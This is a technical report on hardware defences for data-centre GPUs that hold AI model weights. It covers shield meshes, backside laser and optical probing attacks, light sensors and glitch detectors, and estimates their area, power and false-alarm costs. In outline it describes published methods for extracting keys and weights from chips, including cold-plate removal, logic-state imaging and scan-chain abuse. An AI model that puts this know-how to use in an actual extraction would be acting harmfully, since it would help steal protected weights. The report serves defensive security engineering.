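A mesh with one wire every micrometre would need an estimated 800 m of wire to cover an 800 square mm GPU die. That spacing is close to the pitch implied by the block areas and grid sizes that Briais and colleagues list, although their text gives 97 nm.

At 0.2 pF per mm, the whole mesh has a capacitance of 160 nF. If each wire carries random bits, it has to charge from zero to one in a quarter of the clock cycles on average. The power at 0.75 V and 100 MHz is therefore

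0.25 × 160 nF × (0.75 V)² × 100 MHz = 2.25 W

The meshes on two dies would need 4.5 W, or 0.3% of Blackwell Ultra's maximum of 1,400 W. The drivers, generators and comparators would add to this, but a designer could reduce the power by running the meshes more slowly.

The extra logic would be small too. Straight wires running along the longer side of a 25 by 32 mm die would form about 25,000 lines. Even if each line needed 100 transistors for its driver and comparator, the total would be 2.5 million of the die's roughly 104 billion transistors. Sending the comparators a separate copy of every line's bits through a lower layer would take another 800 m of wire. A designer could avoid most of that wire by placing a second, synchronised pattern generator beside the comparators.

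A pitch of 1 micrometre is probably too coarse for SL5, however. A rough check uses the formula from Wang and colleagues, with clearances from their 32 nm library and mesh wires half as wide as the pitch. It also assumes that the attacker can shave a mesh wire down to the minimum width that still carries its signal. On these assumptions, the mesh protects a wire 3 micrometres below it from machines with an aspect ratio of up to about 5, half of what the best machines achieve. Halving the pitch to 0.5 micrometres raises the limit to about 11. It also doubles the wire length to 1.6 km and the power to 4.5 W per die, which is still acceptable. The best machines could still reach wires closer to the mesh.

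### Competing with the power supply for metal

Delivering the supply current is a harder problem than powering the mesh. The two dies draw an estimated 1,250 A, so about 625 A enters each die through its solder bumps. The upper metal layers spread this current across the die and carry it down to the transistors. With a 0.8 V supply, an extra resistance of 13 millionths of an ohm per die would lower the voltage by 1%. Making up that loss would take about 10 W across both dies, more than twice the power used by the 1-micrometre mesh. A mesh that displaces too much power wiring could therefore add more to the chip's power use through this loss than through its own operation.

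A mesh in the top layer has to share that layer with thick power wires and bump pads. With a bump every 150 micrometres, the pads would interrupt the mesh in about 36,000 places on each die. The top layer's wires are also coarse, so the mesh would have wide gaps for an attacker to drill through. A mesh below the power wiring could be much finer, but thousands of vertical power connections would have to pass through it, and it would take space from signal wires. Adding a metal layer for the mesh would avoid some of this competition for space, but it would require more manufacturing steps and current would have to cross another layer. Defects in the mesh could also make an otherwise working die unusable.

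Wang and colleagues say that an active shield takes up at least one whole metal layer, which makes it unsuitable for cheap chips or chips with few layers. An expensive GPU with many layers might have room for one. But the layers differ in thickness and pitch, so giving up a fine signal layer would have different effects from giving up a thick power layer. There is no published measurement of a mesh sharing a GPU's metal with a power network of this size. The estimates above show that a designer can add little resistance, but they don't show how much a particular mesh would add.

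Flip-chip mounting also makes the mesh less useful. The mesh faces the package substrate, so an attacker has to lift the die off the interposer to drill through it. That disconnects the power and the HBM, and the attacker would have to restore both around the drilled holes to read weights in use. Reading a stored key may require reconnecting only a small part of the chip. In either case the back of the die is easier to reach, and *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) calls this exposure a serious security hole. Moving power delivery to the back, as Monta, Sonoda and colleagues (2021) did for stacked security chips in *3-D CMOS Chip Stacking for Security ICs*, could free metal on the front for a mesh.

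### Whole die or selected blocks

The conflict with power delivery nearly disappears if the mesh covers only a small security block. The table compares a full-die mesh with one over a 4 square mm block, the estimated size of a complete secure element. All numbers are estimates and assume a pitch of 1 micrometre.

| | Whole die, 800 mm² | Security block, 4 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh wire | 800 m | 4 m |
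| Mesh power | 2.25 W | 0.011 W |
| Bumps in the same area | About 36,000 | About 180 |
| Secrets under the mesh | Keys and weights on the die | Keys inside the block |

A block that draws less than a tenth of a watt can take its power from the side, so the designer could leave out the bumps above it and use the whole top layer for the mesh. The main difficulty is choosing which circuits to put inside the block. A designer starting from NVIDIA's H100 would have to either move the session keys out of the copy engines, give each copy engine its own mesh, or accept weaker protection there. Wires that carry keys between blocks also need protection, particularly if they are long and run in the upper layers.

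Designers could try the same selective approach on the memory interface, where the weights enter the die. A standard HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires, so eight stacks have 8,192, which is 32 times the 256 wires that Gao and colleagues shielded in their AES engine. Internal shields might cover those wires on the GPU die, but the same unencrypted signals continue through the interposer to the HBM, where a mesh on the die can't protect them.

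## Attacks through the back of the die, and light sensors

A mesh over the wiring leaves the back of a flip-chip GPU open to anyone who removes the cold plate, because near-infrared light passes through bare silicon. Failure analysts, the engineers who find out why a chip doesn't work, depend on this because metal layers on the front hide the transistors. *Application of Advanced Backside Optical Techniques in ASICs* describes how they polish the back of a chip to get a clear view. Attackers can rent the same microscopes by the hour, and the Chaos Computer Club conference talk *Laser Beams & Light Streams* (2025) covered how to build affordable laser tools.

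### How infrared light reaches the transistors

Photons with wavelengths beyond about 1.1 micrometres have too little energy to free electrons in silicon, so the silicon absorbs hardly any of the light. Slightly shorter wavelengths still get through a die, but they free some electrons on the way. Whether a laser frees electrons or only warms the silicon determines which sensors can detect it.

Laser fault injection works by freeing electrons in the silicon. Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues explain in *A 286 F2/Cell Distributed Bulk-Current Sensor and Secure Flush Code Eraser* (2018) that these electrons and the positively charged "holes" they leave behind drift apart wherever there is a voltage across the silicon. This causes a brief current, which can flip the bit in a memory cell or register. Metal on the front of the chip can't block a beam that arrives from the back.

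Other techniques read data without disturbing it. In laser voltage probing, the attacker focuses a beam on one spot and records the reflection, which varies slightly with the voltage on the transistor. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes sampling the reflection repeatedly to reconstruct a waveform, which requires the chip to repeat the same operation many times. Laser voltage imaging scans the beam over an area and maps the transistors that switch at a chosen frequency.

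Both techniques need a signal that changes, but laser logic-state imaging can read static bits. The attacker stops the clock and adds a ripple to the supply voltage, which shows up in the light reflected from transistors that are switched on. One scan can therefore capture the contents of many registers. Thermal laser stimulation also reads static bits. The beam warms one small spot at a time, and the resulting change in the chip's supply current reveals which transistors are on.

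State imaging undermines masking, a smartcard defence against power analysis. Masking splits each secret into several random shares, and its security proofs assume that the attacker can probe only a limited number of wires. An image of all the registers contains every share. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) therefore questions the assumption. A speaker at the NII Shonan Meeting went further and argued that designers should build hardware that detects such attacks and responds to them.

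### Chips that attackers have read from the back

The first well-known attack through the back of a secure chip used ion beams and needles instead of light. In *Breaking and Entering through the Silicon* (2013), Helfmeier and colleagues dug through the silicon, captured decrypted data from the processor's bus, and changed the chip's security fuses. The front-side defences of the time did not protect against this.

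Later teams extracted secret data from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer sets by loading an encrypted file. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik and colleagues used laser voltage probing to read the decrypted file from a 28 nm FPGA. The optical work and reverse-engineering took less than 10 working days in total, and the silicon did not need polishing. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke and colleagues used that technique to recover a 256-bit key from a small battery-backed memory on a 20 nm FPGA. The rest of the chip was off, so sensors on the main supply could not have responded.

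An attacker first has to find the right transistors among billions, and the chip's test circuitry can help. Most large chips link their registers into scan chains, which let the factory shift test data in and out. Manufacturers restrict access to these chains before selling the chip. Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, used the chains to locate registers and then read sensitive data from them optically, even after test-mode access was restricted. They also reconstructed a scan chain that its designers had deliberately obscured.

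An attacker can also find a circuit through its supply wiring. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) combined logic-state imaging with heat images, varying individual supply rails to show which parts of an unfamiliar chip they feed. A GPU also has several supplies. Giving the security block its own supply helps separate it from the compute logic, so its sensors have a quieter environment, but it would also make the block stand out in such an image.

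Newer work has moved from keys to software and model weights. *FEAL*, presented in October 2026, used optically captured waveforms to reconstruct what firmware was doing on two commercial microcontrollers, one with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. *Kraken* (2026) used infrared images only to find where to measure, by mapping the compute blocks of a GPU inside a larger chip. It then extracted weights through electromagnetic emissions.

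None of these targets was a data-centre GPU. Such a GPU has much smaller transistors than the FPGAs and gives off far more heat than the microcontrollers, and both differences make the attack harder.

### Does light still resolve a GPU's transistors?

A microscope cannot focus light to a point. The University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021) gives the smallest resolvable distance as

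R ≈ λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air NA is below 1, so light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre resolves about 500 nm at best. A solid immersion lens, which sits directly on the silicon, can raise NA to about 2.5 and bring the limit down to about 200 nm.

Each Blackwell die has about 104 billion transistors on roughly 800 square mm, or about 130 per square micrometre. At that density, a 500 nm spot would cover about 25 transistors on average, and a 200 nm spot about four. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) concludes that individual gates at 7 nm and below are very hard to see with optical tools, even with immersion lenses. The paper acknowledges that laser probing has extracted keys from a 28 nm FPGA, but predicts that the method will be difficult to use on ordinary logic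 made with the newest processes.

However, the attacker may not need to see single transistors, because a register that stores one bit typically uses 20 to 30 of them, about as many as the 500 nm spot covers. Tajik and colleagues succeeded on a 28 nm chip with a resolution of only about 1 micrometre. Fuses and the circuits that drive long wires are also larger than ordinary gates. On a GPU, these larger circuits include the memory interface, where the weights arrive unencrypted. Poor resolution therefore protects the dense logic better than the parts attackers would most like to see.

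Laboratories are also improving the tools, since chip-makers need to diagnose their own faults. Below 10 nm, signals from neighbouring transistors mix, and *Extracting signals in crosstalk environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026) uses controlled laser stimulation to isolate the target. Visible light offers finer resolution, but silicon absorbs it strongly. One study listed in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) used it through silicon only 10 micrometres thick, whereas a GPU die is normally several hundred micrometres thick. An attacker who thins the die that far risks breaking it, and a thickness sensor could detect the change.

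Limited resolution is therefore a weak basis for an SL5 defence. It makes reading a GPU slower and less certain than reading a 28 nm chip, but the limit depends on the attacker's laboratory equipment, and an SL5 adversary may be years ahead of published work.

### Running a GPU without its cold plate

Two GPU dies of standard thickness absorb only about 2 joules per degree of warming. If they produced 1,000 W with no cooling, they would warm by about 500 degrees per second, and the GPU would have to shut down within a fraction of a second. By this estimate, an attacker can't simply lift the plate off a working GPU and point a laser at it.

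An attacker can keep an exposed GPU from overheating in two ways. The first is to cool it as failure analysts cool exposed processors, with liquid sprays or transparent diamond plates, which let light through while carrying heat away. The second is to leave the compute blocks idle, since reading a key at start-up requires only the security block to be active. An idle die still leaks current and needs some cooling, but much less than under full load.

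An attacker who wants the keys in fuses can take a stolen GPU to a laboratory and spend weeks on these preparations. Weights are harder to get because HBM loses its contents without power, so the attacker would have to persuade someone to load the model again after exposing the die. If the GPU has not detected that its cold plate is missing, it can still use its identity key to sign a valid attestation report. A customer who rents GPUs from a dishonest data centre could therefore send weights to a machine on a laboratory bench.

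A GPU's existing temperature sensors could help detect a removed cooler at little extra cost. A bare die heats up much faster than a cooled one at the same power draw, so firmware could compare temperature rise with power draw at start-up and refuse to use its keys if they didn't match. This would catch careless attackers, but someone with a good transparent cooler could probably reproduce the normal heating curve.

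### Sensors for fault-injection lasers

The simplest light sensor is a photodiode, a junction in the silicon that produces a current when light frees electrons in it. With a few photodiodes, a smartcard can detect that someone has opened its package in a lit room. A laser spot is only a few micrometres wide, so sensors for detecting lasers need to be closely spaced or react to effects that spread beyond the spot.

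Bulk-current sensors do the latter. They monitor the contacts that hold the underlying silicon at a fixed voltage, where almost no current flows in normal operation. When a laser frees electrons, the current spreads through the shared silicon and reaches sensors some distance away. Matsuda and colleagues placed 336 of them over an AES encryption engine in a 180 nm chip, at intervals of 60 by 6 micrometres. Flipping a bit took a pulse of about 500 microamperes, and they designed the sensors to respond at 200. An alarm disconnects the engine from its power supply and drains the remaining charge, which in simulation erased the data ten times faster than disconnection alone.

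A third type uses ordinary logic gates. Light disturbs the output of an inverter, the simplest gate, so an array of inverters can detect it. Standard design software can place the array among the circuits it protects. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) describes a chip that combines an all-digital laser detector with circuits that check the engine's arithmetic. The chip was made in the Intel 4 process, which is much closer to a GPU's process than 180 nm is, and had no measured loss of speed.

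*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) cites area overheads of 28%, 20% and 3% for laser sensors and argues that such sensors can stop most laser attacks. The three figures measure different things. The 28% comes from Matsuda and colleagues and includes the eraser. The 20% comes from a 2023 paper by Zhang, Lin and colleagues on a detector; its title refers to laser voltage probing, so the detector addresses reading signals more than fault injection. The 3% is He and colleagues' figure for the inverter array in the Intel engine.

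The table adds a 2025 reading detector and scales each overhead to a GPU. The last two columns apply each percentage to two 800 square mm dies and to a 4 square mm security block, assuming the percentage stays the same on a different circuit and process.

| Sensor | Process | Detects | Published area overhead | Estimate: both GPU dies | Estimate: security block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-current sensors and eraser (Matsuda and colleagues) | 180 nm | Fault injection | 28% | 448 mm² | 1.1 mm² |
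| Photosensors (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) | n/a | Reading | 20%, as cited by He and colleagues | 320 mm² | 0.8 mm² |
| Inverter array in the Intel engine | Intel 4 | Fault injection | 3%, as cited by He and colleagues | 48 mm² | 0.12 mm² |
| Leakage monitoring (Alioto and colleagues) | 28 nm | Reading | 4.35% | 70 mm² | 0.17 mm² |

The dies are already at the reticle limit, so any area listed in the fifth column must be taken from compute or cache. Even the sensor that needs the most area is practical over a security block. Commercial sensors exist for that purpose, such as Thales' *LASER Pulse Detector*, which is about the size of 2.5 simple gates in a 55 nm process and fits among ordinary logic. Running two copies of a circuit and comparing the results has a much larger overhead, which Matsuda and colleagues put at over 200% in area and power. They note that an attacker with several well-aimed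 laser pulses can still defeat it.

On a GPU, bulk-current sensors would take up area and could also raise false alarms from cosmic rays. Cosmic rays flip bits through the same mechanism as lasers, and researchers first proposed these sensors in 2006 to detect such natural errors. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (Knechtel, 2021) notes that natural and malicious faults are hard to tell apart. At the spacing that Matsuda and colleagues used, two GPU dies would need about 4.4 million sensors and would present 13,000 times as large a target to cosmic rays as their AES engine. A sensor array over the whole GPU would therefore need either a milder response than erasing every secret at the first alarm or a rule that ignores isolated events.

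But a mild response gives up much of the protection. A laser attack extracted the key from the unprotected Intel engine after 6.6 million encryptions, and the countermeasures multiplied that number by 111, to about 730 million. This matches their 99.1% coverage, because an attacker who can keep trying needs about 111 times as many attempts when 0.9% of errors go undetected. The engine can do that many encryptions in about a second at full speed, although a real laser attack would be slower. If the chip instead locked at the first alarm, an attacker who needed eight undetected errors would have roughly a 1 in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> chance of success, assuming that each error escapes detection independently.

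### Sensors for lasers that only read

A light sensor that detects a fault-injection laser may miss a laser used to read data from the chip. At the longer wavelengths used for this optical probing, the light frees almost no electrons, so a photodiode or bulk-current sensor has no current to measure. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) states that conventional photosensors fail to trigger during optical probing because the beam affects the silicon through heat. It suggests using ring oscillators instead, which are loops of gates whose speed changes with temperature.

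*Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors* (Alioto, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also detects the heat, using the protected logic itself as the sensor. The chip briefly disconnects a block of logic from its supply and measures how fast the voltage falls. Transistors leak exponentially more current as they warm up, so the voltage falls faster in a block heated by a laser. In extensive attacks on a 28 nm test chip, the margin between normal operation and an attack was well above six standard deviations, and the chip needed no calibration after manufacture.

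The method took up 4.35% of the area, which the team calls 13.3 times better than the previous best. That implies the earlier design took up about 58%, far more than the 20% that He et al. cite for a detector from some of the same researchers. The 58% and 20% figures may refer to different coverage or a different baseline, so 20% is uncertain as a planning figure.

On a GPU, leakage monitoring would have to work beside compute blocks that heat up and cool down with every change in workload. It also has to interrupt the power supply of each block it checks, which slowed the test chip by up to a few percent. A security block could pause briefly without a noticeable effect, but pauses would be noticeable in matrix units that run almost continuously, and synchronising them across 160 compute blocks would complicate the design further.

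Light sensors are useful even if the attacker can keep the laser below the detection threshold, because lowering the power slows the attack. According to the patent *Detector Scheme for Detecting Laser Voltage Probing Attacks*, the time needed grows with the square of the reduction in laser power, so an attack at a tenth of the power takes 100 times as long. The patent sets the practical limit at several hours, after which the attack no longer works. Someone reading a single key wire might accept the delay, but weights enter the GPU over thousands of wires, and a single beam would have to read them one place at a time.

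Logic-state imaging can be detected in a different way, by the stopped clock and the ripple on the supply voltage. *Polymorphic Sensor to Detect Laser Logic State Imaging Attack* proposes gates that change their function when the supply voltage ripples. The sensor detected every attack at room temperature, but only in simulation. A GPU's supply voltage also ripples whenever its workload changes, so false alarms are likely unless the sensor is in a block with a steady supply. *Chypnosis* also describes an attack that lowers the voltage to freeze a chip, possibly before the chip can respond to an alarm.

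### Coatings, scramblers and meshes on the back

*Defense-in-Depth* lists three ways designers can also try to keep the light out. An opaque layer on the back blocks the beam, and the chip monitors the layer in case someone removes it. Another sensor measures the thickness of the silicon to detect polishing. Tiny pyramids in selected areas inside the chip scatter the reflected light and scramble the attacker's measurement.

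Anything on the back of a GPU has to let about 0.6 W per square mm through to the cold plate. The temperature rise across a layer is the heat flow multiplied by the layer's thickness and divided by its thermal conductivity. With typical conductivities, this gives the following estimates:

- An opaque metal coating 1 micrometre thick adds a few thousandths of a degree.
- A mesh of wires embedded in 2 micrometres of glass adds just under one degree.
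- A plastic film 25 micrometres thick adds about 75 degrees.

Local hot spots would increase these values severalfold. GPU cooling therefore works with a metal coating or a thin mesh made with chip-making methods, but not with a plastic sensor film.

Connecting the mesh is harder than cooling it. The transistors that drive and check its wires are on the other side of the silicon, so the signals need vertical connections through the die. These connections are usually a tenth of a millimetre long or less, and a standard die is several times thicker. The manufacturer would have to thin the GPU dies, which leaves less silicon to spread heat sideways from hot spots. A passive coating needs no such connections, but it only delays an attacker unless the chip can detect its removal.

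Thickness sensors would not have stopped Tajik and colleagues, who did not alter the silicon. They are more useful on a GPU because the visible-light methods that would improve resolution require a very thin die. Pyramids should hardly affect cooling if they cover only small areas, but they require changes to the manufacturing process. Parvin, Sill Torres and Drechsler (2026), in *Integrating Optical Probing Security Evaluation Framework Into ASIC Design Flow*, call such changes costly and often impractical, and propose testing protective circuits and layouts during design instead. This reasoning applies especially to GPU designers who buy capacity on a foundry's standard process.

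### Power wiring on the back

Chip-makers are starting to put metal on the back of the die for reasons unrelated to security. Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 processes move the power wiring there, which shortens its path to the transistors and frees space on the front for signals. Blackwell and Rubin use older processes with power wiring on the front. TSMC aims A16 at high-performance computing, so later data-centre GPUs could plausibly use it.

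The change also turns the chip over. The manufacturer bonds the front of the wafer to a blank silicon carrier, thins the original silicon almost down to the transistors, and builds the power wires on the exposed side, which then faces the package substrate and receives the supply current. The blank carrier now sits under the cold plate, with the signal wiring below it and the transistors below that. Light from either side can reach the transistors only through gaps in the metal.

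Failure analysts also lose their view, so manufacturers have a reason to add other means of access. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) reports that at the group's November 2025 meeting, NVIDIA's William Lo described a shift towards test and diagnostics, with probing-friendly architectures planned earlier in the design. If designers leave windows in the metal or expose more registers to test equipment, attackers could use them too. The scan-chain results suggest that restricting access before sale may not be enough.

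Turning the chip over also changes how an attacker would probe it with needles. On today's GPUs, the attacker can dig through the exposed silicon to a signal wire, as Helfmeier and colleagues did on a security chip, but has to pass between the transistors without damaging the ones that matter. With power wiring on the back, the signal wires lie between the cold plate and the transistors, so the attacker can reach them through the blank carrier without crossing the transistor layer. A shield mesh in the top signal layers, now free of power wiring, would lie across that path. Heat from the transistors would have to pass through the mesh and all the other signal layers to reach the cold plate.

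## Voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitch detectors

An attacker can disturb a chip's supply voltage or clock without using a laser or removing the cold plate. Chip designers detect these attacks with circuits that check whether the logic still runs on time. These circuits take up little area, even across a whole GPU. Choosing an alarm threshold is harder, because a GPU disturbs its own supply voltage whenever its workload changes.

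### How a glitch makes a register store a wrong value

A register copies the value on its input at a clock edge, the moment when the clock signal rises. The input has to be steady for a short time before the edge (the setup time) and for a short time after it (the hold time). Between two edges, a signal leaves one register, passes through logic gates and arrives at the next. If the clock period is T, the circuit works as long as two conditions hold:

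t<sub>launch</sub> + t<sub>slowest</sub> + t<sub>setup</sub> ≤ T

t<sub>launch</sub> + t<sub>fastest</sub> ≥ t<sub>hold</sub>

Here t<sub>launch</sub> is the time the first register takes to output its value, and t<sub>slowest</sub> and t<sub>fastest</sub> are the delays of the slowest and fastest routes through the gates. At an assumed GPU clock of 2 GHz, T is 500 picoseconds. If the left side of the first condition totals 450 picoseconds, the condition fails when a voltage drop slows the whole route by more than 11% or a clock edge arrives more than 50 picoseconds early. An attacker breaks the second condition by speeding up the gates, so that a new value arrives while the register is still storing the old one.

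A register whose input changes at the wrong moment may hover between zero and one before it settles, a state called metastability. Liu and colleagues compare it to a ball on top of a hill that can roll down either side. A brief rise in voltage can also cause a fault, because the supply voltage then swings below its normal level.

Researchers have two explanations for electromagnetic faults. The pulse may lower the supply voltage in one part of the chip and slow the gates there, or it may disturb the registers directly as they sample their inputs. Liu and colleagues report evidence that both can happen in the same attack. A sensor that measures gate delay detects the first mechanism better than the second.

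### Types of detector

The oldest type is the voltage comparator, an analogue circuit that compares the supply voltage with a stable reference and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. In *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (2022), Nemiroff and Tokunaga of Intel say analogue sensors are precise and detect each kind of disturbance independently. But a voltage comparator doesn't detect clock glitches, and designers have to rework analogue circuits for each new manufacturing process. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, recommends combining several hardware and software measures.

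Digital sensors measure gate delay instead. A ring oscillator, the loop of gates that can also sense a laser's heat, slows down when its gates do. A counter records its cycles over a fixed interval, and a low count reveals the slowdown. A short glitch may barely change the count. A 200 MHz ring completes 20 cycles in 100 nanoseconds, and a 5-nanosecond glitch that slows it by 20% removes only a fifth of a cycle. *ChipletQuake* (2025) notes that ring oscillators also use a lot of power, and uses a time-to-digital converter instead. The converter sends a signal along a chain of delay elements and records how far the signal gets before the next clock edge.

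A replica circuit imitates a slow path through the chip's logic. Each clock cycle, it sends a signal through an adjustable chain of gates and compares the result with an undelayed copy. If the voltage drops or the clock edge arrives early, the signal doesn't reach the register at the end of the chain in time, and the two values differ. The Razor technique instead checks the real paths for inputs that change just after a clock edge. He et al. report that Razor detectors can use as few as three extra transistors, but that the technique needs additional buffers on fast paths and misses skipped clock cycles.

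A delay-locked loop is a circuit that adjusts its own delay until it matches the clock, so it can serve as a record of the clock's normal behavior. The monitor that He and colleagues built at Rice University uses one this way.

Coil-based detectors sense the attacker's probe rather than the fault. The coil is part of an oscillator on the chip, and the oscillator's frequency shifts when a metal probe comes close. The chip can therefore raise an alarm before the attacker fires a pulse or records any emissions. He et al. consider these sensors excellent against this type of attack but unable to detect other timing faults.

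Coverage is a problem on a large die. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024), which uses coils to find malicious circuits, reports that a single coil over a whole chip picks up too much noise, and proposes an array of coils with adjustable sizes and positions. On a GPU, such an array would compete with the power wiring for metal. The coils could also be useful against optical attacks, because removing the cold plate, a large piece of metal near them, would probably shift their frequency.

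### The Rice University monitor

The Rice monitor checks how long the clock signal stays high in each cycle. When the clock rises, a chain of delay lines produces an early marker and a late marker. In normal operation, the clock falls between the two. If an attacker shortens the clock pulse, the clock falls before the early marker. If an attacker lowers the voltage, the gates in the delay lines slow down, so the early marker is delayed until after the clock falls. The monitor raises its alarm in the same cycle.

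He and colleagues sort clock glitches into twelve types: two ways of adding a pulse, two of skipping one, four of changing how long the clock stays high or low, and four of shifting its phase. One monitor detects nine of them. The other three change only the low part of the clock cycle, and a second monitor that measures that part detects them. The team suggests alternating the two kinds of monitor across a chip in a checkerboard pattern.

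The team built the monitor in a 65 nm process, with ten copies on each chip, and reported results for 50 test devices. Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres. It works with clocks from 2 MHz to 1.26 GHz, at supply voltages from 0.5 to 1.4 V, and at temperatures from −40 to 125 °C. It draws between 0.2 and 1.12 milliwatts over nearly the same clock range.

The gap between the two markers, called the acceptance window, determines the monitor's sensitivity. The team injected twelve types of 500-picosecond glitches into a 250 MHz clock. With a window of up to 400 picoseconds, a pair of monitors detected all twelve. With a window of 500 picoseconds or more, the pair could no longer reliably distinguish eight of them from normal variation in the clock. A 400-picosecond window is a fifth of the 2,000 picoseconds that a 250 MHz clock stays high in each cycle. At 2 GHz the clock stays high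 for only 250 picoseconds, so a GPU version would need a window of about 50 picoseconds to keep the same proportion.

The monitor also detected supply glitches as small as 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds, and 10 MHz interference equivalent to 60 millivolts peak to peak. It responded to freeze spray and hot air but correctly ignored a slow change from −40 to 125 °C. The team had no equipment to test electromagnetic pulses but expected them to act like voltage glitches. It is therefore unknown whether the monitor detects pulses that disturb a register directly.

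Two further designs, which are simulated layouts in a 28 nm process and have not been fabricated, take up 459 and 374 square micrometres and reach clock speeds above 2.5 GHz, enough for a GPU. He and colleagues also list a clock monitor that another team built in a 5 nm process. It handles clocks only up to 40 MHz and takes up about 4,800 square micrometres, calculated from its size relative to the process.

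### Intel's detector in shipped processors

Intel has put a replica circuit into mass production. InfoconDB's listing for the conference talk *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022) describes it as the company's first active detection of fault injection in high-volume products. Intel developed the circuit to monitor voltage droops, temperature and ageing, then adapted it for security. It protects the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small processor that the computer's security depends on. An alarm resets the CSME and leaves everything else running.

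Most of the work went into calibration. At a fixed clock speed, the CSME's circuits start to fail below a certain voltage, which Nemiroff and Tokunaga call vGlitch. Factory equipment measures each chip's replica delay at normal voltage, calculates the delay setting that corresponds to vGlitch, and burns it into fuses. Intel tested this procedure on sample chips spanning the range of manufacturing variation, checking for missed glitches and false alarms.

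The sensor's first version missed some glitches. Raising the delay setting from 84 to 92 let it detect a wider range of them, but at 96 it no longer gave meaningful detection, so the useful range of settings was only a few steps wide. After Intel corrected vGlitch and calibrated new chips, the sensor detected attacks at every glitch length and raised no false alarms. Intel then used this procedure for all its 12th-generation Core processors. Riscure, an outside testing laboratory, attacked several of them with voltage, clock and electromagnetic disturbances, without success.

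Nemiroff and Tokunaga do not say how many chips Intel tested or for how long, so "no false alarms" can't be converted into a rate. They also exclude attacks that modify the package, and acknowledge that the sensor misses attacks that raise voltage and clock speed together. Intel (2026) still lists the circuit among its platform security features in the *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*.

Glitches are much easier to detect with a sensor in the CSME than in a GPU's compute logic. The CSME is a low-power processor on a separate chip from the main CPU, so large load changes in the CPU do not pass directly through the CSME's supply. Even there, Intel warns that a sensor set too sensitively would flag normal voltage droops as attacks.

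### Load steps that resemble attacks

A data-centre GPU can go from idle to full load in less than a microsecond. Its current can change by 2,000 A per microsecond or more (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026, *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*). The voltage regulator can't respond that quickly, so capacitors on the die, in the package and on the circuit board supply the missing charge. The capacitors closest to the circuits respond fastest but hold the least charge. The supply voltage droops as each set of capacitors runs down before the next takes over, and these droops can add up. Designers usually allow the voltage to vary by 5 to 10%.

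In *GPU Voltage Noise* (2015), Leng, Zu and Reddi simulated voltage droops on NVIDIA's GTX 480, an older graphics card with 15 compute blocks. The worst droop ranged from 4.6% to 12% depending on the program. Fast droops affected small groups of neighbouring blocks, typically when a block stalled and then received a burst of work. Slower droops affected the whole chip when many blocks waited for memory and resumed together. They had checked the simulated worst cases against hardware.

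| Event | Size | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local droop on a GTX 480 (Leng and colleagues) | Up to 12% for all droops combined | About 10 ns, from a frequency near 100 MHz | Simulation |
| Chip-wide droop on a GTX 480 (Leng and colleagues) | Up to 12% for all droops combined | About 1 microsecond | Simulation |
| Normal tolerance (Zahner and colleagues) | 5 to 10% | n/a | Design rule |
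| Smallest supply glitch detected by the Rice monitor (He and colleagues) | 120 mV, or 10% of a 1.2 V supply | 9 ns | Measurement on a 65 nm chip |

The smallest glitch that the Rice monitor detected is about as large and as long as a local droop on the simulated GPU, so at that sensitivity the monitor would raise false alarms during ordinary work. Public droop measurements for current data-centre GPUs are lacking. These GPUs draw much more current than a GTX 480, but much more effort also goes into stabilising their supplies, so the old percentages are only a rough guide.

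However, a detector can work without identifying the cause of a droop, as long as it raises an alarm before the voltage falls far enough to cause errors and stays silent during droops the chip can tolerate. Leng and colleagues measured safety margins of up to 23% of the supply voltage on four graphics cards. If a card had that margin and a worst droop of 12%, the alarm threshold would have to fit into the remaining 11 percentage points. Manufacturing variation, temperature and ageing also take up part of that range.

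The GPU's power network also makes it difficult to crudely glitch the compute supply. Designers set the network's maximum impedance by dividing the permitted droop by the largest expected change in current. The limit is 64 microohms for a 5% droop on a 0.8 V supply and an assumed change of 625 A, half the estimated total current. An attacker would have to draw almost 1,900 A through the same impedance to lower the voltage by 120 millivolts. This protection is weaker if the attacker can modify the board or control the voltage regulator. A security block with its own small supply is easier to both glitch and monitor.

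Changes in power delivery could make droops easier to distinguish from attacks. Data-centre designers are starting to move voltage regulators from beside the processor to directly beneath it. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, this nearly halved the inductance of the current loop and lowered the impedance peak that causes the slowest droops. The faster droops still depended on the capacitors and power-plane layout, so the droops that most resemble short glitches would probably remain.

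### Adaptive clocking, local thresholds and voting

Many processors respond to droops by briefly slowing their clock, a technique called adaptive clocking. This lengthens T in the setup condition, so gates slowed by the droop still finish in time. *X-OPM* (2026) cites work on adaptive clocking in IBM's POWER9 processor and on a droop-mitigation system in a 7 nm Hexagon processor.

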